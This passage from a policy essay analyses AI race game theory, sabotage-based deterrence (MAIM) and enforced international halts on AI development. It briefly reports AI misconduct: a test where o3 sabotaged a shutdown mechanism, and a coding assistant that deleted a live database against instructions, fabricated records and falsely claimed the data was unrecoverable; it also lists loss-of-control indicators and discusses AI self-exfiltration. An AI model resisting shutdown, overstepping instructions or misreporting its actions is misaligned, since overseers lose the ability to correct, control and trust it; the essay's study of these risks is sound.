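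The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose that an accident would reduce each country's payoff by 100, and that A puts the risk at 30 per cent and B puts it at 10 per cent. A then believes it faces the payoffs in the second table, and B believes it faces those in the first. B accelerates whatever A does, so a promise of restraint from A would not change B's choice. If A could persuade B that the risk was 30 per cent, B would have a reason to hold back, as long as it expected A to do the same. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risk, but note that differing perceptions could change their results.

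With these numbers, a country should be careful if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is greater than 20 divided by the shared cost. That threshold is two thirds when the shared cost is 30, and one fifth when it is 100. Katzke and Futerman use payoffs of 10 each if both countries hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, which supports their view that verification could be far from perfect. But their payoffs are as arbitrary as the numbers above, and a smaller gap between the payoffs for restraint and racing would call for much better verification.

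Without enough trust, the size of the danger stops mattering. If A is sure that B will accelerate, A gains 20 by accelerating as well, whether the shared cost is 10, 30 or 1,000, because it will pay that cost anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion in a model where a failure harms every player. The players race as if the risk were not there. ("Preemption" in the title means deploying first, not attacking.)

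This result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer added 30 to the shared cost and B raced, A would get 0 by racing and 10 by holding back. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the other country did, so neither would need to trust the other. Abraham and colleagues mention that a second racer could raise the risk, which seems realistic for accidents, but they leave that case for future work.

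Restraint is harder to sustain when AGI seems closer. Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries stick to their strategies over many rounds, AGI may arrive in any of them, and AI brings in some income until then. With a shared cost of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable if being careful earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, being careful has to earn at least 10 more. If countries can detect cheating in earlier rounds, each can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats.

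### When better safety leads to more danger

If a low accident risk produces a prisoner's dilemma, then making AI safer can make countries less careful. Suppose that the shared cost is 30, both countries are holding back, and each expects 60. A new technique then makes hurried development less dangerous and cuts the shared cost to 10. Both countries now have a reason to accelerate, and they end up worse off, each expecting 50. A smaller improvement, to 25, would not start a race by itself, but it would raise the trust that each country needs to keep holding back from 67 to 80 per cent.

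*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the danger of a disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. If they can hide their capabilities, a slower pace is harder to maintain.

But if the two countries were already racing, the same technique would help them by raising their payoffs from 30 to 50 without changing what they do. A technique that instead lets careful developers work faster would raise x, the careful country's chance of coming first. If x rose from 0.25 to 0.4, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 20 to 8, and even a shared loss of 10 would be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. In the Armstrong model too, the risk falls when full safety slows teams less relative to the range of their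 capabilities. A therefore has more reason to welcome a technique that reduces how much caution slows developers than one that makes carelessness less dangerous.

### When a player can attack

Teams in the Armstrong model choose only how careful to be, and countries in the RAND model choose only how fast to go. Katzke and Futerman discuss war at length, but neither player in their game can start one. War is only one of the things that lower the payoff from racing, and the shared cost in the RAND model plays the same role. So if A expects B to race, A can only race too or fall behind, however frightened it is.

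Suppose instead that A can sabotage B's project and force it back to careful development, with k subtracted from A's payoff for doing so. With the other numbers unchanged, A's payoffs if B accelerates are as follows.

| A's response | Shared cost 10 | Shared cost 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back and leave B alone | 30 | 10 |
| Race as well | 50 | 30 |
| Sabotage B and race | 70 − k | 50 − k |
| Sabotage B and hold back | 60 − k | 60 − k |

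When the shared cost is 10 and k is below 20, A does best to sabotage B and race ahead, which is the power-shift motive. When the shared cost is 30 and k is below 30, A does best to stop B and hold back too. This is the loss-of-control motive, and it grows with the danger. A model without attacks leaves out these options, so it makes racing look more unavoidable than it is.

The table assumes that the sabotage works and that B does not retaliate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, lets both players, the United States and China, choose sabotage. In the first version, a prisoner's dilemma played once, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds possible "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and what the paper calls preemptive strikes,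 each of which makes the competition worse. Root adds existential and systemic risks, including misalignment, only at the end. These risks accumulate over time and could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

In Root's model, the two countries sabotage each other before anyone has a reason to fear an accident, and that fear may bring them closer to an agreement. This is consistent with the table above, where, with a shared loss of 30, A gets 60 if B holds back voluntarily and 60 − k if A has to force it. A therefore prefers an agreement it trusts, but if it doesn't trust B, the same fear makes sabotage more attractive.

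A large lead may be less safe than the Armstrong model implies if rivals can attack. In that model, a large lead makes the race safer because the leader can be careful and still win. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a state on course for a decisive advantage gives its rivals a reason to attack, because they fear its power. They see three ways to avoid this. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no need to race them. The leader might hide its progress, but they think this is unlikely to work for such a large project. Or the rivals might believe that they could still win, which requires a close race with no time to spare for safety. A leader may therefore have to choose between a lead that provokes an attack and a close race that makes an accident more likely.

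A threat of sabotage might also make B more careful. With a shared loss of 30, B gains nothing by accelerating if A is certain to force it back, and it loses whatever the sabotage destroys. Katzke and Futerman suggest that once leaders understand the danger, the prospect of conflict may be enough to enforce an agreement. But for the threat to work, B would have to believe that A could detect the acceleration in time and would rather accept the losses from an attack than join the race.

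## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known policy proposal based on threats of sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed it in March 2025, partly as a forecast of what states will do anyway and partly as advice on making it less dangerous. They expect states to try to disable a rival's most dangerous projects, whether they fear an accident or the rival's success. They think a government that foresees this will have a reason not to start such a project.

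The name MAIM alludes to Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could still destroy the other after a first strike. The resemblance is loose, since a state practising MAIM acts without waiting to be attacked. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call this preemption, although much of it would be preventive action in the sense used here.

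### What the proposal contains

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from the AI-assisted research of 2025. They consider a recursion the most likely route to dominance, because a lead of a few months could grow very large while it runs. They also think it could plausibly lead to an accident, because people would have little chance to check what the systems were building.

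A state that objected to a rival's recursion would start with espionage, move on to covert interference and cyberattacks, and physically damage data centres only if the milder measures failed. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain this escalation ladder to each other in advance and to discuss which projects would provoke a response. They recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and not fortifying them so heavily that rivals become alarmed. States would later add verification, such as checks on the location of AI chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states have a more stable arrangement.

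The ladder is the same whichever danger A fears, but A needs different reassurance from B in each case. A could count B's chips to estimate how large a system B can train, but could not learn from that count whether B's engineers could correct the system or switch it off.

### What the fear of an accident adds

A's threat is believable if A would rather carry it out than live with the consequences of B's project. Fear of an accident makes the threat more believable, because B's good intentions would not reassure A. It also gives states that would tolerate a stronger ally a reason to object to B's project. Hendrycks and Khoja write that even allies would be gravely concerned about a recursion, since a loss of control would threaten them too. If friendly governments object for the same reason as A, B will find it harder to dismiss the threat as an enemy's bluff.

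A state that fears an AI accident would also stay afraid after changes that would reassure a state worried about power. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, points out that dominance depends on the gap between two countries' AI. China need not expect to lose its independence if its systems stay nearly as good as America's, and it might keep up by stealing American models. Neither near-parity nor theft would reassure China if it feared an accident, because it could lose control of its own system, and a stolen model would be one more copy that someone had to control.

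Promises of restrained use have a similar weakness. Delaney suggests that the United States could forbid its models from ever helping to overthrow a foreign government by writing this rule into their specifications, the documents that set out how they should behave. That might weaken the power-shift motive. But the rule is useful only if the models follow it, and a state that fears loss of control doubts that they will.

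The usual moral defence of MAIM applies less well when a state fears an accident. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state seeking total dominance through AI is the coercive one, and that its rivals are defending themselves. That answer doesn't fit B, which seeks no dominance and plans to harm nobody. A would have to justify its threat by the risk that B imposes on other countries, and B could reply that it thinks the risk is small and that it bears more of it than anyone else. A deterrence policy that covers accidents has to threaten well-meaning states as well as ambitious ones, and the well-meaning states may suspect that the concern about accidents is a pretext.

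The policy also requires A's government to believe in the danger, because it will not risk a war over a danger it doubts. B doesn't have to believe in it, as long as it thinks that A does. Delaney reports that influential people in China seemed more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, would lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to doubts about foresight that many analysts in the US national security establishment already know the arguments, and that one should assume Chinese analysts are just as alert. They may be right about the analysts, but a head of government would still have to risk war on their advice to prevent a kind of accident that has never happened. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the proposal's backers expect MAIM to become the default "as nations wake up to this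 possibility", which implies that most had not yet done so.

Delaney gives rough probabilities for each step of the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These estimates are one person's judgements and don't isolate the fear of an accident. Delaney lists a takeover by a misaligned AI among the reasons for the first estimate, but most of his discussion concerns what America would do with its power.

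Fear of an accident might raise the third figure. Delaney argues that the United States would probably retaliate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. But if China feared an accident enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own AI, so the United States could accept a joint slowdown without handing China the lead.

### Whether B would give in

Rehman and colleagues also objected that deterrence adds little if B loses its project either way. B would be about as badly off giving up the project as losing it to sabotage, so B might as well try. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also doubts that the attack would hurt a determined rival enough to deter it.

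The earlier model, with its made-up payoffs, can show when the objection holds. B gains 100 from success and loses 100 from an accident. If A stops the project, B gets nothing from it and loses whatever the sabotage destroys. The last two columns give the chance of successful sabotage above which B would rather abandon the project.

| B's estimate of the accident risk | B's expected value without interference | If sabotage destroys 10 | If sabotage destroys 40 |
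|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 80 | 89% | 67% |
| 0.30 | 40 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 10 | 50% | 20% |

If sabotage destroys little besides the project, it has to be almost certain to succeed for A's threat to deter B. The table also shows that B is hardest to deter when it is most confident in its own safety measures, even if that confidence is mistaken and B is therefore the government that most needs to stop.

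Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a rival determined to continue. A could threaten only the riskiest methods, above all a recursion, and leave B free to use slower ones. Suppose B puts the accident risk at 0.10 whichever method it uses, and the slower method would reduce its gains by 5 per cent. B expects 80 from the fast method and 75.5 from the slow one. If sabotage would end the project and destroy a further 10, a chance of sabotage just over 5 per cent would make B choose the slow method. If B could still switch to the slow method after an attack, the chance would have to be about 31 per cent. Both figures are far below the 89 per cent that A would need to make B give up AI altogether.

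This is a good answer to the objection, at least where B isn't racing anyone. If a competitor might overtake it in the meantime, B loses much more than 5 per cent by using the slow method. A would also need to be able to tell which method B was using, and B would have to trust A not to sabotage the slow one.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival could protect itself only by spending heavily on fortifications, which would slow it down. They also argue that fortifying its data centres and refusing to negotiate would confirm its belligerent intentions to other states. This second point has little bearing on accidents. A peaceful government might fortify its data centres because somebody had threatened them, and A would learn nothing from that about whether B could control its system.

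### Where to draw the line

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no equivalent of a nuclear launch. A country can advance by small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis, speaking for himself and not for MIRI, discusses an older proposal to enforce an international halt on AI development, by air strikes if necessary. He observes that this proposal, like MAIM, assumes a level of progress that other states can detect and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

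Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable line, and that Abecassis is wrong to fear it could be over in days or weeks. Most projections, they write, put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If it proved too late to act once a recursion had begun, states could use the same monitoring to enforce an earlier line. Both sides are guessing how long a recursion would last, since nobody has run one to the end. Delaney thinks that if AI advances slowly enough, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage, and China would have no reason to attack. But people can also lose control of AI slowly, so a slow advance would give A more time without removing its fear that a rival's AI will escape.

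Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of a Russian jet or drone over NATO territory. Russia cannot be sure what would lead NATO to shoot it down, and is more cautious as a result.

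A government knows when it is blacking out a foreign city or flying jets over a border. B, however, would not choose to lose control of its AI, and it may not know how close it is to doing so. If A threatens to sabotage "unsafe AI" in general, B cannot tell whether another six months of testing would protect it. A ban on recursion is clearer, because B's managers know roughly how much of their research they have handed over to machines. They could still hand it over gradually and insist that people were in charge throughout.

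Recursion is also only one way to lose control of AI. In a passage that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, Hendrycks and colleagues mention automated research that advances faster than its safeguards, armies and companies that become too dependent on automation, and an individual who deliberately releases a powerful system. A ban on recursion would not cover the last two. A could threaten to punish B's government for failing to stop the individual, but that threat may not deter the individual.

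### Whether sabotage would work, and what it might start

Critics and defenders disagree about how much damage an attacker could do. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild, move its work elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the targets are hard to hide. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

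These claims are compatible if the aim is delay. Delaney counts a six-month delay as a success. By Gan's figures, that could be enough time for B to make its system much safer, but only if B spent it on safety research.

A more serious worry is that sabotage could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China wanted to sabotage American AI, it would have to consider that, and might prefer American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the American position on cyberattacks to show that vague threats can deter. But if Washington counts its AI data centres as critical infrastructure, the same threat also deters sabotage of those centres.

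Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM by arguing that it depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. A covert attack can indeed disable a project even if the victim never finds out who was responsible. But they also want early, limited attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line, and this works only if the rival at least knows that somebody attacked it on purpose and why. If the rival mistakes the sabotage for a hardware fault, it will replace the hardware and carry on. It can also retaliate if it identifies the attacker.

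Mazarr's greatest concern is instability. He quotes an earlier essay with his RAND colleagues Rehman and Karl Mueller, which predicts "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Neither side could be sure when its rival was about to reach the critical point, so each would watch the other with near-paranoia and easily misread what it saw. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how this could escalate. If each side expects an attack as it approaches superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first.

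Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the critics are really complaining about the race to superintelligence. They argue that states would fear each other's projects even without a written doctrine, and would escalate sooner without agreed signals and some transparency. This is persuasive if MAIM is compared with a race in which states have no agreed rules, but less so if it is compared with a world in which states have promised not to attack, as Mazarr recommends. Under MAIM, officials would prepare and rehearse attacks and expect their counterparts to do the same, so a false alarm would be more likely to lead to action.

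Fear of an accident contributes less to the cycle Arnold describes than fear of a rival's power does. A state that attacks first to protect its own project wants to win the race. If it feared only accidents, it would do better to pause. But an accident could happen inside rival B's laboratory during a recursion, before any launch. State A therefore couldn't count on having until a launch to act, and even a week spent looking for better evidence might be too long.

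Whether the risk of war is worth taking depends on what one expects to happen otherwise. Delaney compares a war that goes nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China does nothing to stop. Someone who thinks researchers have almost no chance of making AI safe without a long pause may accept attacks on data centres to get one. Someone who expects researchers to succeed without a long pause, or who thinks nuclear war could lead to a nuclear winter, will put avoiding escalation first.

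### How sabotage could make an accident more likely

The possibility of sabotage gives B a reason to hurry. The RAND essay that Mazarr summarises points out that a state could escape the threat by reaching superintelligence before anyone attacked its project. Suppose B can finish its system in three months with an accident risk of 0.3, or in twelve months with a risk of 0.1. With the payoffs used above, it expects 40 from the hasty project and 80 from the careful one, so it chooses the careful one. Now suppose A has a 10 per cent chance each month of stopping either project. The hasty project then has a 73 per cent chance of being completed and the careful one only 28 per cent, so B expects about 29 from haste and 23 from care. Even without counting the damage from sabotage, haste is the better choice whenever the monthly chance exceeds about 7 per cent.

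If B could rely on A to attack only hasty projects, the threat would encourage careful work, as in the case where A threatened only the fast method. Under an indiscriminate threat, every extra month of testing exposes B to more risk of attack. Whether MAIM makes accidents more or less likely therefore depends largely on whether A can recognise careful work from outside and is willing to leave it alone.

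Some forms of sabotage could also make B's system less safe. Delaney mentions that China might corrupt an American training run, or claim to have done so, so that the United States could no longer trust its models for military use. This would benefit a state that fears American power, but it would be an odd goal for one that fears an accident, because the Americans might use the corrupted model anyway without knowing what was wrong with it.

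Secrecy is another likely response. Arnold expects rivals under MAIM to adopt strict secrecy and counterespionage, and perhaps to spread disinformation that understates their progress. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy of fortifying AI projects, concealing their progress and threatening massive retaliation against saboteurs. A government that relied on such secrecy might treat even a published safety warning as helping the enemy.

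Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects, so that rivals could see what was going on and would not need to resort to missiles. But some of the barriers that keep intruders out of a data centre also make it harder for an AI to copy itself out. If A fears that B's AI will escape, A has a reason to want B to have good security, even though that makes B harder to watch and sabotage.

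Dispersal could be the most damaging response. If B moves from one enormous data centre to many hidden ones, A cannot easily destroy them, but B's operators also have more places to reach if they need to shut everything down. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM has the same drawback, since he advises the United States to hide, disperse and fortify parts of its AI infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues have the stronger argument here. They want to keep AI projects concentrated and vulnerable, which would also make it easier to switch off a system that had escaped control.

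In such an emergency, B might even want help. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' scale of warning levels includes a threshold beyond which operators cannot restore a system to a safe state without destructive measures. If B knew it had lost control, it could ask foreign governments with the means to disable its data centres to do so. B would then have to admit the accident quickly to states that had been preparing to attack it.

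### What A could see of B's failing control

Most of the debate about monitoring concerns a rival's progress. Arnold first argues that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count, but may be a poor guide to how close a country is to superintelligence. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with R1, a model it had developed with far less infrastructure than its American competitors used. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to follow and be spread over many laboratories. Spying to monitor a rival can also look like spying to overtake it. Arnold gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and order sabotage, when the chips were for a nationwide cloud computing service.

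A loss of control would be harder still to observe, because a well-run project and a failing one can use the same buildings and chips. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer the most detailed list of what to look for. They borrow a method that American intelligence services developed during the Cold War to warn of attacks. Analysts first list indicators, which are developments that would be worrying, and then watch for indications, which are evidence that those developments are happening.

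The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation) and drift (a gradual weakening of safe behaviour). Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a test by the research organisation Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions reduced such behaviour but did not eliminate it in every model.

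The list is for developers and policymakers, not for spies watching a hostile power. Developers would look for many of these signs in their own records, such as unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions, gaps in a model's written reasoning, or unlogged changes to the model. To see them, A would need an informant or a deep intrusion. Testing models that B sells or publishes could tell A something, and Arnold notes that leading Chinese companies increasingly release theirs openly. But a recursion would involve unreleased models, and A might find nothing wrong with the public ones.

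Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Worrying behaviour appears only in research at Level 1, in isolated cases of ordinary use at Level 2, and in consistent patterns at Level 3. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures don't work. A might hope to learn of incidents in public products from Level 2 upwards, but they warn that the systems may already be widely used by Level 4. At the highest levels, the systems may also act too fast for people to contain them.

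The scale would make a poor trigger for an attack, because an incident can meet most of the conditions for Level 4 even though nobody would bomb a data centre over it. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the data could not be restored. People contained the incident quickly, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in it. It therefore meets three of the four conditions for Level 4, all except widespread incidents.

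Even a fairly good warning sign can mislead A. Suppose that one in ten projects like B's would end in a loss of control, and that a warning sign appears in 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the others. If A sees the sign, the chance that B will lose control is about 31 per cent, so a state that attacked whenever it saw the sign would attack a safe project more than two times out of three.

Now suppose that B's secrecy hides half of the true warnings, so that the sign appears in only 40 per cent of the dangerous projects. The risk when A sees the sign is then about 18 per cent, so A has less reason to act on it. But the risk when A sees nothing is now nearly 8 per cent instead of under 3 per cent, so A has less reason to relax, and a nervous A might attack without seeing any sign.

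A could also mistake an escaped AI for a deliberate attack. Wildeford and Delaney raise the possibility of attacks by autonomous systems with no clear operator. If B's AI escaped and broke into A's networks, A might think B had ordered the intrusion, and B's denials would be hard to distinguish from those that governments routinely make. B might likewise blame a malfunction in its own systems on sabotage by A. A hotline would help in both cases, provided the two governments had agreed beforehand what evidence to share.

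### Doing without the threat

Mazarr thinks the sudden leap to overwhelming power that MAIM addresses is unlikely to occur. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and to take years to turn into practical advantages, so no single moment would give one country the chance to dominate the rest. He also expects AI to cause a growing series of separate dangers, including misuse by terrorists and cases where systems do harm on their own. Some could be very serious, but attacking another country's AI industry would not solve them.

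Mazarr calls his alternative "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather better intelligence on the other's progress and on signs of misuse or loss of control, and the United States would invest enough in AI to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make its society harder to damage, through better cybersecurity, protection of infrastructure and plans for operating during a breakdown. Mazarr argues that this is closer to what kept the Cold War stable. Each superpower's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate deterred the other, whereas MAIM would make a first strike the normal way of enforcing the rules.

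Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. A promise not to attack would also bind A even when it had strong evidence that B's system was about to escape. If A kept the promise, it would have to rely on persuasion and its own defences, but a government that expected extinction would probably break the promise.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it before deciding how to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to protect its AI industry from disruption and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes. They do not aim to win the race to AGI or slow it down, so their strategy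 does not directly reduce the chance that B has an accident. Defences against B's AI-enabled weapons might also help somewhat against an AI that B no longer controlled.

Resilience might still affect whether A attacks. In the earlier model, if A has no share in B's gains, it stops B for good when the accident risk exceeds 0.20. If better defences cut A's loss from an accident from 100 to 50, the threshold rises to 0.40. The same defences also weaken A's motive for an attack that would only delay B. If A's share is worth 100, its net benefit from the delay falls from 15.5 to 5.5. A larger share of the wealth made A more eager to cause such a delay, whereas resilience makes A less eager to attack in both cases. A also doesn't have to trust B to provide resilience.

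A country also has selfish reasons to build such defences. Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), describes AI competition as a marathon and measures a country's success by its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that was slower to reach advanced AI later overtake the one that got there first. According to Jackson, resilience matters more as AI accidents become more severe and spread more easily through infrastructure and supply chains.

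Resilience measures such as backup power and hospital plans can reduce the damage from what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, but they cannot help a country survive human extinction. A government that expects extinction will therefore find little comfort in them and may again consider stopping B by force.

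## Using force to uphold a halt, and what international law allows

Some writers want governments to agree in advance to halt the most dangerous AI development and to use force against anyone who breaks the halt. Their main reason is the risk of losing control of AI. A rival's growing power matters less in these proposals than in MAIM, partly because the states that enforce the halt must also obey it.

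### What the proposals would permit

The best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME in March 2023. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, asked governments to shut down every large training run, cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap as training methods improve. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster of AI chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

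Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made a longer case for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Article XII* of a draft treaty on the book's website authorises "protective actions" against attempts to build superintelligence. MIRI included a nearly identical article in a full draft agreement that November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under this agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitors those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total, outside a monitored facility.

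*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Plan A, a scenario offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and the two countries enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can destroy computers the other has added since the deal.

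| | Yudkowsky's essay | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act? | The states that agreed to the halt, including nuclear powers | Any member, without a prior vote | The United States and China |
| Against whom? | Anyone with a forbidden data centre, including countries that never signed | Any state or group, including non-members and former members | Each other's new data centres |
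| On what evidence? | An intelligence report | "Credible evidence" of a present or imminent attempt to build superintelligence in breach of the rules | A breakdown of the deal, which both sides can monitor |
| After which steps? | He sets out none | Sanctions, asset and visa restrictions, and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency | Mutual inspection, but no detailed procedure for disputes |

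### How an agreed rule differs from a threat

A can judge whether B has exceeded an agreed limit more easily than whether B will lose control of its system. If A makes a unilateral threat, it has to make the harder judgement, and B may never accept it. Under the MIRI draft, A can point to a numerical limit that B accepted and then exceeded. Satellites can spot large data centres, and according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the book's website, anyone who went inside one would recognise it. Establishing what the chips are computing is harder, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to them. They also want members to offer asylum to whistleblowers.

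B would also get a hearing, with 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could then call for an inspection. B would have to open the site within 24 hours to inspectors both sides had approved. If A did attack, it would have to publish its reasons and state what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or overthrow B's government. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack afterwards.

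These safeguards are weakest for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. An inspection requires consensus on the Council, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The other could take the refusal as a sign of guilt and attack based on its own evidence, skipping the sanctions and the appeal to the UN if it thought time was short. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

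The limit is also only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much computing power it would take to build a system that people cannot control. A might therefore bomb a project that broke the rules but would never have produced such a system. The draft reduces this risk by covering only activities aimed at superintelligence, but then A has to judge B's purpose after all.

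### Outsiders, nuclear powers and false alarms

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to Yudkowsky's essay on the grounds that he was proposing to attack countries whether or not they had signed up to the ban. Scher and colleagues would also apply their halt to countries that had not signed up, because they think a narrower one would not last. They estimate that an American pause might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. They would first offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, then apply sanctions.

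According to *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the book's website, no country would refuse a ban if it understood the threat, because its own people would die too. Yet Scher and colleagues would keep military force in reserve, partly for leaders who they think are wrong to expect a recklessly built superintelligence to be beneficial. Those leaders would see the two strongest AI powers threatening to bomb a competitor over a danger it doesn't believe in. To a country that never signed, the rule that others agreed on would still be a unilateral threat, made by a larger group of states.

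A halt is harder to enforce against states with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 as precedents for protective action. None of these targets had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which had tested one, faced sanctions, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these did not stop its programme. All these campaigns were directed at suspected weapons programmes, so they are weak evidence of whether states would use force to prevent an accident.

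The United States and China are the most likely to violate an AI halt, and both have large nuclear arsenals. Yudkowsky still wants nuclear-armed allies to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. This position is much harder to defend if the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, the estimate Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts, than if extinction is nearly certain. It is harder still to defend if a strike would only delay the project.

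The risk from false alarms adds up because a halt could last for decades. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that a false alarm led to an attack on a country that had broken no rule, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 20 per cent over the 11 years of Plan A and about 45 per cent over 30 years. The evidence might also get worse with time. Scher and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 40 in five years' time, and A would have to find a project that fits in one room. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into more efficient training methods as well as large training runs.

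### Making data centres easy to switch off

Plan A is meant to make enforcement possible without an air strike on a nuclear power. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast summary, describes two methods. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or each could build its new data centres in a third country that its rival can reach more safely. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that neither would have to bomb the other's homeland. About 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in data centres large enough to declare, and the monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new one. The hope is that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the public ones.

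A kill switch would let A turn off B's system even if B's own engineers had failed to, which no threat or payment could do. It would not help if the system had already copied itself to other computers. B would also have to accept that A might use the switch in an ordinary dispute. B's main protection is that it could shut down A's new data centres in return, but this deters A only if A depends on them about as much as B depends on its own.

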